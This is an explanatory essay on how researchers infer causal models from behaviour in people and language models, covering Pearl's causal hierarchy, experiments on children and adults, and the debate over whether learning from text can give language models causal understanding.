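# Measuring causal understanding in people and language models from their behaviour

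## Causal models and the behaviour that can reveal them

Causal understanding is the ability to work out what causes what, and to use that knowledge to predict, act and explain. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, usually by asking questions about small invented situations. Researchers now put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know what *causal model* a person or language model uses. A causal model represents which variables affect which, and how strongly, and can be used to work out what an action would do or what would have happened if something had been different. Researchers can't observe this model directly, so they infer it from behaviour.

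Two neighbours, Ana and Ben, have noticed that a lawn is wet after any night when the sprinkler ran. Ana thinks the sprinkler waters the lawn. Ben thinks the rain wets it, and that the sprinkler reaches only the flower beds and runs on rainy nights because a pump starts it whenever the rain barrel overflows. Both would say that the lawn will almost certainly be wet after a night with the sprinkler running. During a drought, somebody offers to connect the sprinkler to the mains and switch it on by hand. Ana accepts, but Ben fetches a hose because he doesn't expect the sprinkler to wet the lawn. Only this choice reveals that their causal models differ, since their predictions were the same.

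### Graphs, equations and interventions

A *causal graph* is the part of a causal model that shows variables as points and direct causal influence as arrows. Ana's graph is rain → wet lawn ← sprinkler. Ben's is sprinkler ← rain → wet lawn. Whether an influence counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. If water pressure is added, for example, a single arrow may become a path of two. A missing arrow is more informative than a drawn one because it rules out a direct influence, while a drawn arrow only allows for one. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, say it is unclear whether people who draw such diagrams appreciate this.

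*Structural equations* specify how causes combine, which the graph leaves open. Each variable that has causes in the model gets one equation. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a simple version of Ana's model needs one equation: Wet lawn = 1 if Rain = 1 or Sprinkler = 1, and otherwise 0. Ben's needs two: Sprinkler = Rain and Wet lawn = Rain. The equations run only from causes to effect.

Much of this framework comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his *Turing Award Lecture*, Pearl (2021) uses a weight hanging on a spring to show why the direction matters. Let X be the weight and Y the length, with X = 1 and Y = 2X (a simple form of Hooke's law). The equations X = Y/2 and Y = X + 1 have the same solution, X = 1 and Y = 2. To model raising the weight to 3, we replace the equation for X with X = 3 in each pair. Hooke's law then correctly gives a length of 6, while the second pair gives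 4.

Replacing an equation in this way represents an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. An intervention is written do(X=x), and it removes the arrows into X from the graph. Switching the sprinkler on by hand, do(Sprinkler=1), replaces Ben's equation Sprinkler = Rain with Sprinkler = 1 but leaves Wet lawn = Rain unchanged, so he expects the lawn to stay dry in a drought.

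Observing a value and setting it can even lead to opposite conclusions about its effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which physicians prescribe a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, and only people with a natural resistance to the disease show that symptom. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if officials gave the drug to everybody, and 40% would survive if they gave it to nobody. An agent that mistook the difference in recorded survival rates for the drug's effect would recommend a harmful policy.

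### Three levels of question

In a two-page note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he pairs with seeing, doing and imagining. For the lawn they might be:

- Association: the lawn is wet. How likely is it that it rained?
- Intervention: if somebody switches the sprinkler off tonight, how likely is a wet lawn tomorrow?
- Counterfactual: the sprinkler ran last night and the lawn is wet. Would it be wet if the sprinkler had been off?

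A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The counterfactual question about the lawn is like the intervention question, except that it concerns a single night whose outcome is already known. To answer it, we keep what the evidence shows about that night, change only the sprinkler, and work out what would have followed. Pearl's lecture has a similar example about a pavement, in which the season influences both the rain and the sprinkler. A running sprinkler suggests a dry season, so the pavement would probably have been dry if the sprinkler had been off. No experiment can check a counterfactual directly, because nobody can run the same night twice.

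### Two causes of one effect

Ana's graph is a *collider*, a structure in which two independent causes share one effect: C1 → E ← C2. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, use it to compare people with more than 20 language models. To describe how the causes combine they use the leaky *noisy-OR model*, in which each present cause has its own independent chance of producing the effect:

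P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

C1 and C2 are 1 when the cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The *causal strengths* m1 and m2 are the chances that each cause, when present, produces the effect. The *leak* b is the chance that the effect occurs when neither cause is present, as when dew wets a lawn. The effect is absent only if the leak and every present cause fail to produce it, so the formula multiplies their chances of failure.

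Let C1 be rain and C2 the sprinkler. Each occurs on half of all nights, b = 0.1, and both causes have strength 0.8. The lawn is wet with probability 0.1 when neither cause occurs, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 when exactly one occurs, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 when both occur.

A wet lawn is stronger evidence of rain if the sprinkler was off than if it was on. Rain and no rain were equally likely beforehand, so belief in rain depends only on how probable each makes the wetness. With the sprinkler off, rain makes a wet lawn 8.2 times as likely (0.82 against 0.10), so belief in rain is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10) = 0.891. With the sprinkler on, rain makes a wet lawn only about 1.2 times as likely (0.964 against 0.82), because the sprinkler would probably have wet the lawn by itself. Belief in rain is then 0.540, close to the 0.5 it started from.

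This is called *explaining away*, which means lowering belief in one cause of a known effect after learning that another cause was present. Dettki and colleagues measure it as the difference between the two beliefs, here 0.351. It depends on each cause being able to produce the effect without the other. If a lawn usually got wet only when a tap was open and a pump was running, then learning that the pump ran could raise belief that the tap was open.

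In this model, the sprinkler gives no information about rain until someone looks at the lawn, so the probability of rain should be 0.5 whether the sprinkler is on or off. A reasoner commits a *Markov violation* when they know nothing about the effect but still let the state of one independent cause change their belief about the other, for instance by judging the probability of rain to be 0.6 with the sprinkler on and 0.45 with it off. The name comes from the causal Markov condition, the rule that, given the values of its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects.

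The three questions about the lawn can be answered from the same numbers. If all one knows is that the lawn is wet, the probability of rain is 0.660. If somebody switches the sprinkler off, the probability of a wet lawn is the average of 0.82 and 0.10, which is 0.46. The counterfactual takes one more step. On sprinkler nights the lawn is wet with probability 0.892, and with probability 0.46 rain or dew would have been enough to wet it. So if the sprinkler ran and the lawn is wet, the probability that it would have been wet anyway is 0.46 / 0.892 = 0.516. This is higher than 0.46 because the wet lawn is evidence of rain or dew.

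### What researchers can record

Experiments on people collect ratings, choices and words, which are rarely as complete as these calculations. Only some of these measures have a counterpart in language models.

| People | Nearest record from a language model | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratings | Numerical answers | Yes, with the same wording and scale |
| Choices between options | Answers to the same choice, or actions taken through software | Yes for the choice itself; the stakes may differ |
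| Experiments they choose to run | Actions in the same task, in text or simulation | Yes, if both see results in the same form |
| Explanations | Explanations and written reasoning | In part |
| Reading times, eye movements | No counterpart | No |
| No direct counterpart | Token probabilities | No |

Probability ratings are the easiest responses to compare between people and language models. Dettki and colleagues took the material that 48 students had worked through in an earlier experiment, turned it into a single written prompt, and asked language models for the same judgment from 0 to 100. The comparison is still imperfect because the students differ among themselves, whereas the researchers set the models to vary as little as possible from run to run. An average across students is therefore compared with something close to a single fixed answer.

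Token probabilities are the chances that a language model assigns to each possible next piece of text. They can show that an answer of "70" was only slightly more likely than "50", which a person's rating does not show. The spread of ratings in a group of people is not equivalent, because it mixes differences between individuals with each individual's own uncertainty. Reading times and eye movements show where a person slows down or looks back. The number of words in a language model's reasoning is a poor substitute for these measures, since length depends on training and settings as well as on difficulty.

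Explanations from both people and language models need careful interpretation. Asking a language model for a *chain-of-thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, can change the answer. A person thinking aloud while deciding is a closer match to this than a person explaining a judgment afterwards. Researchers also have to turn the words into a graph. Ambuehl and colleagues review a study in which people wrote down what they thought had raised inflation, and two research assistants coded each reply as a causal graph. When one coder drew a link between two factors, the other drew it 77% of the time. They produced the same whole graph for 51% of replies. Where one coder's graph had at least one indirect effect, the other matched it only 21% of the time. Written explanations can show which variables a person has in mind, but they are much weaker evidence of how the person connects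 them.

The little evidence available does not favour asking people to draw their causal graph instead. In an experiment that the same review describes, Ambuehl and Huang gave people 100 rounds of experience with three yes-or-no variables, then asked them for a full list of probabilities, including probabilities under interventions, and for a drawing of their graph. The lists predicted people's choices well, but the drawings predicted neither the choices nor the lists. However, a full list becomes unmanageable as variables are added, and going through it may suggest causal links that a person had never considered.

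Choices can, in principle, reveal a causal model without any of these reports. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) starts from a person's preferences among interventions. Suppose that on a dry night Ana is indifferent between "switch on the sprinkler" and "switch on the sprinkler and also make sure the lawn is wet". If she cares whether the lawn is wet, her indifference shows that she expects the sprinkler to wet it. If Ben wants a wet lawn but doubts that the sprinkler will wet it, he will prefer the second option. Halpern and Piermont prove that when preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, they can all be explained by a causal model combined with a probability for outside circumstances and a value for each outcome. They also show when only one causal model fits. Schenone (2018), in *Causality*, gives conditions under which preferences correspond to a unique causal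 graph.

Both methods require far more choices than an experimenter could get from a person, as Ambuehl and colleagues observe. A language model can answer thousands of such questions in an afternoon, so this obstacle applies only to testing people. The method in Ellis and Thysen's *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) requires less, because the agent sees a set of data and picks an action. But it assumes that the agent makes no mistakes in fitting a causal model to the data. Its simplest version also excludes graphs in which two unconnected causes share an effect, such as Ana's.

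### Why behaviour leaves several models open

Behaviour is evidence for a causal model, but several models may fit the same behaviour. This is the central problem in any comparison of people and language models, and it arises even when everyone agrees on the causal graph. For example, someone who puts the chance of a wet lawn at 82% after rain, with the sprinkler off, may be assuming a leak of 0.1 and a causal strength of 0.8 for rain, or a leak of 0.4 and a strength of 0.7. Asking about a night with neither rain nor sprinkler would separate the two, since the chance of a wet lawn would be 10% under the first model and 40% under the second.

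Without that question, the difference could be mistaken for a flaw in reasoning. With the higher leak and a strength of 0.7 for both causes, learning that the sprinkler was on lowers belief in rain from 0.672 to 0.536, a drop of 0.136. The drop with the original numbers was 0.351. A psychologist who expected the larger drop would record weak explaining away, even though the smaller drop is correct for a world with many unlisted causes. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, Dettki (2025) estimates the leak, the strengths and the base rate from each agent's answers, and notes that the prompts give language models no instruction to ignore or include unmentioned causes.

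Apparent Markov violations are open to a similar doubt. An agent who thinks rain less likely on seeing the sprinkler run may be mishandling two independent causes, or may be thinking of the season, which affects both in Pearl's version. Some evidence suggests that people do add such connections. In an experiment by Park and Sloman, which Ambuehl and colleagues summarise, participants judged two effects of one cause, such as wearing sunglasses and wearing long sleeves as consequences of living in Africa. Once the cause is certain, the absence of one effect should not change belief in the other. Across several such stories, the absence of one effect lowered ratings of the other from 75.8 to 66.5 when both came about in the same way (strong sun, in this story), but only from 75.1 to 72.0 when the second had a separate explanation, such as long sleeves against malaria. This pattern looks more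 like reasoning with a richer graph than like carelessness. However, rival accounts appeal to a general habit of association or to biased mental sampling of possible cases, and Ambuehl and colleagues know of no account that fits all the findings.

Prediction questions cannot distinguish between X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z, because in all three graphs X and Z are dependent, but become independent given Y. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Pearl's book *Causality*, illustrates this with the sprinkler example. Reversing the arrow from season to rain would not change any of the probabilities, so only an experiment or knowledge of the time order could reveal its direction. The collider, X → Y ← Z, is easier to recognise because, if there are no hidden common causes, it is the only graph on three variables in which two causes are independent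 but become dependent once their effect is known.

Answers about interventions rule out more models, but they still don't identify a single one. The counterfactual figure of 0.516 depends on the assumption that the luck of the night would have stayed the same with the sprinkler off, so that rain which wet the lawn would still have wet it. Suppose instead that changing the sprinkler meant a fresh draw of luck. Every prediction and experiment on the lawn would come out as before, but the counterfactual answer would be 0.489. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that answers at one level generally don't determine the answers at the next, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem.

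An agent's answers may also not come from a single causal model. Ambuehl and Huang tested whether each person's full list of beliefs could come from one causal graph or from a weighted mixture of several. The lists were about three times closer to the best-fitting mixture than to a random benchmark, but a substantial part of the variation in people's beliefs did not fit any mixture of graphs.

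## The view that causal understanding is a model for answering what-if questions

Many philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists define causal understanding as having a causal model of a system and being able to use it to answer what-if questions, including questions about actions that nobody has yet tried. This is the most demanding account of causal understanding, and it makes the clearest predictions about behaviour.

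### Causes as things that would make a difference

The view rests on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he defines X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. For example, heavy smokers often have yellow stains on their fingers, so stained fingers predict lung cancer. Giving up smoking would lower a smoker's risk, but scrubbing off the stains would not. Knowing that smoking is the cause means knowing which of these changes would make a difference.

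In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) require an intervention to override the variable's usual causes, be independent of the other causes of the outcome, and not affect the outcome by any other route. If a hand-washing campaign also persuaded people to stop smoking, for example, lung cancer would become rarer, but the stains still wouldn't be a cause of it. The intervention need not be feasible. Astronomers can work out how the tides would change if the Moon were further away, though nobody can move it.

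Pearl's mathematics shows how an agent that has only observed a system can often predict the effect of intervening in it. Psychologists then asked whether people do something similar. In *A theory of causal learning in children*, Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004) compare causal knowledge to an animal's mental map of a maze. An animal with a map can find a new route from a different starting corner, which it couldn't do if it had learned only a sequence of turns. They argue that a child with a "causal map" can similarly watch events and then invent an action that changes them. They call this capacity for new interventions the hallmark of a causal map. They don't assume that children are aware of any graph, and they compare this to the way people see depth using geometry they couldn't state.

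When psychologists developed the causal-model view, its main rival was the theory that people learn associations between events. Associations explain why a falling barometer makes people expect a storm, but not why nobody tries to prevent storms by holding the needle up. A defender of the theory could reply that people keep two sets of associations, one learned by watching and the other by acting. But Waldmann and Hagmayer point out that somebody who had only watched a system would then have no basis for predicting what an action would do to it. The causal-model view implies that watching can provide that basis.

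Goddu and Gopnik (2024), in *The Development of Human Causal Learning and Reasoning*, use the same idea to distinguish human causal learning from that of other animals. Other animals also learn what their actions cause, but mostly from their own actions and in settings that matter for their survival. Human causal learning is more general, because it extends to arbitrary new devices, and more impersonal, because people also learn from what others do and from events that nobody caused.

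### Four criteria

The view yields four tests of behaviour. Suppose somebody has learned that low air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings storms.

| Criterion | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Telling seeing from doing | Expects a storm when the needle drops, but not when somebody pushes it down | Makes the same forecast in both cases |
| Transfer to new situations | Realises that a barometer in a pressurised aircraft cabin is a poor guide to the weather outside | Is right only in situations like those already met |
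| Counterfactual answers | After a storm, thinks that it would have come even if the needle had been stuck | Thinks that a stuck needle would have prevented it |
| Consistency across questions | Gives forecasts, advice and explanations that fit one causal graph | Denies that the needle affects the weather, but advises holding it up to keep a storm away |

Very young children provide an example of failing the first two tests. Two-year-olds readily learn that one event predicts another, but when the events involve neither a person's action nor one object touching another, they don't spontaneously use that prediction by producing the first event to get the second, whereas children approaching four do.

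A child can pass a badly designed counterfactual test without thinking counterfactually. For example, a child asked whether a lawn would have been wet without the sprinkler may rely on a general rule that lawns stay dry when nobody waters them. The rule gives the right answer if the night was dry but the wrong one if it also rained, so only the rainy night tests whether the child keeps the facts of the case in mind. According to the psychologist David Rose, most tasks don't distinguish counterfactual thinking from this use of general rules. He designed one that does, and that also avoids counterfactual wording. His results from 480 children and 90 adults suggest that genuine counterfactual thinking emerges at about five. Gopnik and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, had credited children as young as two with understanding counterfactual claims about causes. Much of the difference in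 age may be due to what each test required.

Consistency is the least studied of the four because testing it requires asking several kinds of question about one system. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009), in *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children's Causal and Counterfactual Inferences*, asked children which objects could start a machine and whether it would have started without one of them. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, asked adults how an event might have turned out and which of its causes was responsible. Ambuehl and Huang made the most thorough check of this kind. They collected full lists of beliefs, which a mixture of causal graphs fitted only partly.

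### Seeing versus doing

Waldmann and Hagmayer ran four experiments on the first criterion. In the clearest, 48 students learned about three invented substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Some students read that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan (sonin ← pixin → xanthan). The others read that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan (sonin → pixin → xanthan). Both groups studied the same records of 20 animals. They then imagined 20 new animals whose sonin a doctor had either measured or changed, and estimated how many would show raised xanthan levels.

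In the records, pixin was raised in half the animals, and each of the other two substances matched it 90% of the time. An animal with raised sonin therefore has raised xanthan with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, or about 16 animals in 20. Under the second graph, raising sonin by injection has the same result. Under the first graph, the injection removes the arrow from pixin to sonin, so sonin no longer carries any information about pixin. Xanthan stays at its usual rate, 10 in 20. The students' average estimates were as follows, with the correct answers in brackets:

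| What the doctor does | Pixin causes both | Sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan |
|---|---|---|
| Finds sonin raised | 14.8 (16) | 13.7 (16) |
| Finds sonin normal | 3.3 (4) | 3.1 (4) |
| Raises sonin | 9.0 (10) | 14.0 (16) |
| Lowers sonin | 6.3 (10) | 3.1 (4) |

Both groups had seen the same data, so an association between sonin and xanthan could not explain why one group answered 9.0 and the other 14.0 when the doctor raised sonin. The students must have used the graph. They did less well when the doctor lowered sonin. Under the first graph, lowering sonin should also leave xanthan at 10, but the average answer was 6.3, partway towards the answer for only observing that sonin was normal.

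An earlier experiment in the series, with 50 students and five substances, produced the same pattern from more extreme data. Every animal in the records had either all five substances raised or none. Under one of the two graphs, raising histamine should leave sonin raised in 10 of 20 animals, its usual rate, although the students had never seen an animal with raised histamine but not raised sonin. Their average answer was 8.5, but the standard deviation was 6.6, so the average doesn't show that a typical student answered about 10. Some may have answered close to 0 or 20.

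A student could also get 10 by assuming that anything unknown has a 50% chance. To rule this out, Waldmann and Hagmayer varied how common the cause was. They gave 32 new students records in which a bacterium that causes stomach trouble and antibodies had infected either 16 or 4 of 20 dogs. If all the dogs are given a substance that upsets their stomachs, about 15 should have antibodies in the first case and 5 in the second. The students estimated 13.3 and 8.3, so they had used the infection rate, though not fully. A fourth experiment varied causal strength instead. The correct answers for an induced stomach upset were 5 and 10, and the estimates were 7.3 and 8.6. When these were combined with the answers about preventing an upset, the difference was significant only on the more lenient one-tailed test. There is therefore much better evidence that people use the right graph to predict the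 effect of an action than that they use the right strengths.

### Cutting a variable off from its causes

The distinctive step in Pearl's treatment of interventions is removing the arrows into a variable. In *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, Sloman and Lagnado (2002) tested whether people take this step. They told students that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D definitely occurred. A is the only available explanation for D, so all four events must have happened. The students were asked whether A would have occurred if B had not. If people cut B off from its cause, they can infer nothing about A from B's absence, so they should answer yes. They should also say that D would still have occurred, since A would have produced it through C.

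Each of the study's 238 participants saw either this version or one with "if A then B" in place of "A causes B". With causal wording, 79% said that A would still have occurred and 80% said that D would have. With "if–then" wording, the figures were 36% and 57%. The lower figures make sense if some people treated the statements as logic, in which "if A then B" and "not B" together imply "not A".

About a fifth of the participants still didn't answer as Pearl's account predicts. Sloman and Lagnado suspected that questions of this kind were ambiguous, because "if B had not occurred" doesn't specify why B didn't occur, and the reason could be that A didn't occur either. They gave 78 students a simpler case, a rocket ship in which component A causes component B to operate. Asked whether A would still operate if B were *not operating*, 68% said yes. When B was instead *prevented from operating*,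 89% did. Nearly all the students said that B would stop if A stopped, so they weren't simply assuming that the other component would be unaffected.

Sloman and Lagnado's longer 2005 paper, *Do We "Do"?*, compared seeing and doing directly. As Waldmann and Hagmayer describe it, participants read that A usually causes B, that B usually causes C, and that A and C had both happened. When they then considered B's absence, they were more likely to conclude that A had happened if somebody had prevented B than if somebody had only observed that B did not occur.

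In all these experiments the researchers supplied the causal graph, in words or as a diagram. Waldmann and Hagmayer also let students look back at the diagram and the data while answering. They defend supplying the graph by arguing that people nearly always start with some idea of what could cause what (for instance, that switches control lights and not the reverse) and use experience to learn how strong each causal link is. But the results therefore show people using a causal model they were given rather than acquiring one.

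### What children infer about a machine

Gopnik and colleagues studied how children acquire causal understanding, using a box called a *blicket detector*, which lights up and plays music when certain blocks, the "blickets", are on it. A hidden experimenter actually works the switch. In one task, three- and four-year-olds saw block A start the machine, block B fail to start it, and then the two blocks together start it twice. The machine had gone off all three times that A was on it and two of the three times that B was, but never with B alone. The children called A a blicket 96% of the time and B 41% of the time.

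A second task kept these frequencies but changed what they implied. Object A started the machine by itself three times out of three, and object B did so two times out of three. The children now called B a blicket 81.5% of the time, so they had been doing more than counting successes.

A child might still have learned only to associate the word "blicket" with a block and some music. To test this, the experimenter put B on the machine, which stayed silent, then took it off and put A on, which started the music. She added B while the music played and asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had never seen the music stop when a block came off. Yet 75% removed only A, while 12.5% removed only B and 12.5% removed both. When each block had started the machine by itself, half the children removed both. Gopnik and colleagues ask whether Pavlov's dogs, having learned that a bell comes before a shock,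 would silence the bell, but they know of no such experiment on animals.

This is good evidence for the view, because the children had to combine what they had just seen with a general belief that a machine stops when its cause is gone. It does not show how they learned which block mattered. Gopnik and colleagues acknowledge that a child using a simple rule for updating associations would also have picked out A, provided the child treated the associations as causal.

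An experiment by Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik also counts against the simplest association rule. Children of three and four saw A and B start the machine together, then saw A tried alone. They always said that B was a blicket when A alone failed, but only 31% of the time when A alone succeeded. Under the rule, the trial with A alone should have made no difference to B, because B wasn't involved. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths explain the children's answers with Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a probability for each possible causal graph and updates it on the evidence. If half of all blocks are blickets, three equally likely possibilities remain after A and B start the machine together: only A is a blicket, only B is, or both are. The probability that B is a blicket is then 2/3. Once A works alone, "only B" is ruled out and the probability returns to 1/2.

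This account is attractive because it explains how learners can need only a few trials, since they rely heavily on what they already expect. However, other researchers have modified the association rule so that it produces the same effect. The age at which the effect appears is also in doubt. McCormack and colleagues found it in five- and six-year-olds but not in four-year-olds.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

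The main objection to this view is that people often lack these causal models outside such experiments. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, on a seven-point scale. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they tried to answer a specific question about the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots, so it isn't just general overconfidence. One of their explanations is that people can work out much of a device's mechanism by looking at it, and mistake this ability for knowledge they hold in memory.

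If an ordinary person can't explain how a toilet flushes, we shouldn't require a language model to have a full causal model of the toilet to match human understanding.

Defenders of the view can reply that a partial model can still support what-if answers. Someone who knows only that pressing the handle empties the cistern and that the cistern refills from the water supply can work out that, with the supply shut off, the toilet will flush once and then stop. They can't say what would happen if somebody bent the float arm. Their causal arrow from handle to flush is coarse but correct. People can get the missing steps from a plumber if they need them, much as scientists rely on specialists in other fields. And Rozenblit and Keil exposed a failure to describe a mechanism, which is a different task from predicting the result of an action.

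The reply is sound, but if any fragment counts as a model, then someone who has memorised "press the handle to flush" has causal understanding too, and the view no longer excludes much. To avoid this, the view's defenders have to say beforehand which variables the partial model covers, and then ask about combinations that the person has not met. Someone who knows both facts about the cistern should be able to predict the single flush without ever having seen it, while someone who has memorised two separate sentences may not.

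The seeing-versus-doing experiments don't answer the objection, because participants received the graph with the instructions. The blicket experiments come closer to answering it, because the children had to work out for themselves which blocks activated the machine, but a machine with two blocks is much simpler than a flush toilet.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows of the language, from *performance*, what the speaker says on a given occasion. A tired speaker may make a grammatical mistake despite knowing the rule. For causal understanding, competence is having a causal model and being able to reason with it, while performance also depends on memory, attention and how the person understood the question.

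Waldmann and Hagmayer draw on this distinction when they write that their students' answers "are not perfect but clearly reflect the competency" to tell seeing from doing. They suggest that the estimates for lowered sonin were low because the students imagined a normal level falling below normal. Their third experiment shows that this explanation is incomplete. Where infection was common, students expected antibodies in 9.0 dogs after a cure for stomach trouble and in 13.3 after an induced upset. Both answers should have been 15, and a dog cured of stomach trouble isn't below normal in any way. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that some students answered the question about intervening as if it were about observing, but answering that way is a failure on the first criterion.

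Gopnik and colleagues make a similar allowance in advance. They are "almost certain" that adults would make mistakes if asked outright which probabilities fit which causal structure, even if they used the correct assumptions unconsciously. This may well be right, since people also see depth without being able to explain how. But wrong answers alone can't refute a theory on which people can reason correctly unconsciously and still answer wrongly.

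Applying the distinction fairly requires naming the interfering factor, removing it, and checking whether errors decrease. Sloman and Lagnado had attributed errors on the rocket ship problem to ambiguous wording, and clearer wording raised the expected answers from 68% to 89%. Researchers have tested passive learning in the same way. Lagnado and Sloman (2004), in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, found that people who could intervene in a system picked the right causal model more often than people who only watched, and further experiments ruled out the explanation that the two groups had received different information. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, likewise attribute adults' known trouble with rules that require two causes at once to passive evidence, "not a fixed limitation in causal competence".

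Middling results are harder to interpret. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 four- and five-year-olds explored a virtual blicket machine and identified its causes better than chance, but far from perfectly. An average like this could come from children who all have the competence but sometimes make mistakes, or from a group in which only some have it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require asking each child repeated questions.

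Errors would be strong evidence against the view if they persisted when the wording was clear, the data were visible and the stakes were real, especially if a rival theory had predicted their direction. Possible examples include people's recurring mistakes about colliders and answers that change with the story even though the causal structure stays the same.

The same rules have to apply to language models. Failing a question in one wording and passing it in another is as good evidence of hidden competence in a language model as it is in a student. A researcher who attributes people's errors to performance and a language model's errors to a lack of understanding has assumed the difference that the comparison was supposed to measure.

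## The dispute over whether learning from text can yield a causal model

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, without doing any physical experiments itself. Sceptics argue that this training can't produce a causal model, and that the language model's correct answers about causes only repeat what people have written. Their opponents reply that the documents describe many experiments people have done. Some of these opponents have also proved that any agent that chooses well enough under enough different conditions must have learned a causal model, however it was trained.

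Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue the sceptical case with the example of altitude and temperature. A person can learn that higher places are colder by taking measurements at many heights and working out which variable affects the other, or by reading it in Wikipedia. Both the measurements and the article reflect the same physical fact, but in their view only learning from the measurements amounts to understanding. A system that learns from articles also picks up false statements, which would explain why language models are right about some causes and wrong about others.

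### What observation leaves open

The sceptics draw on the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which limits what anyone can conclude from observation alone. For example, if two variables X and Y are always equal, and each equals 1 with probability 0.5, X may cause Y, or a hidden variable U may determine both.

| | X causes Y | Hidden U causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | X = coin toss, Y = X | U = coin toss, X = U, Y = U |
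| Observed data | Both 1 half the time, otherwise both 0 | Both 1 half the time, otherwise both 0 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 1 | 1 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first model, Y follows X, so setting X to 1 guarantees that Y is 1. In the second, Y follows U, so Y is still 1 only half the time. More data of the same kind could not distinguish the two models, because they predict the same observations.

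The theorem extends this to almost all causal models, in the sense that a model with randomly chosen probabilities would have zero chance of being an exception. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that there are no exceptions for the step from observations to interventions. Without further assumptions, no set of observed probabilities is enough to answer every question about interventions.

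The missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a fixed amount of information answers every observational question, however many variables there are. The information needed to answer the interventional questions grows with the square of the number of variables, as does the number of possible arrows between them. These are worst cases, but they show that a system could become excellent at predicting observations and still lack most of the information it needs to predict the effects of actions.

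The theorem applies to people too. A child who only watched a blicket detector, with no prior idea of what makes machines start, couldn't work out what starts it either. Children learn more because they try things, expect some causes more than others, and listen to what adults tell them. So the theorem shows a learner needs something besides observation, and the dispute is about whether text provides it.

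### Causal facts as data

Zečević and colleagues accept that learning from text might yield a causal model. They describe a "loop hole" in the theorem, which is that the data may state the causal assumptions a learner needs. Their example is that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of having many laureates, while poor countries have neither. Among the countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many laureates, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter. A learner can't infer this from statistics on chocolate and prizes alone, but it can if the data include a sentence saying that wealth causes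 both.

"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" calls a causal model "meta" if observations from it answer questions about interventions in another causal model. A collection of documents is like this because its sentences describe what causes what. The paper then conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and the model learned to repeat it because doing so reduced its training error. Such a model would be a "causal parrot".

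This weakens one of their own arguments. They conclude that language models are not causal partly because the theorem rules out causal inference from purely observational data. But if documents state causal facts, they aren't purely observational data about the world, so the theorem doesn't apply. That leaves only the claim that language models don't generalise, meaning that they never combine the facts they were trained on to answer a question whose answer nobody wrote down.

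Their experiments give this claim mixed support. They asked 20 questions about chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, and two other models of the time, Luminous and OPT, answered 50% and 20% correctly. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly. Zečević and colleagues suspected that it had seen the questions, since an early version of their paper was already online. But GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things with names like "quab" and "blaong", and they raised no such suspicion about this test. GPT-4 may have read that causes form chains, but applying that rule to things it almost certainly hadn't read about is more than repeating facts.

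Better evidence for the sceptics came from a test that asked models, in five wordings, which variables cause which in six published causal graphs. GPT-3 produced noticeably different graphs when only the wording changed. An agent that consulted a single causal model should not add or remove arrows because the question says "causal connection" instead of "causality". GPT-4 was no more accurate overall. Of the five graphs on which both models could be scored, it came closer than GPT-3 to the published version on one, tied on one and did worse on three. Both models are old, however, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

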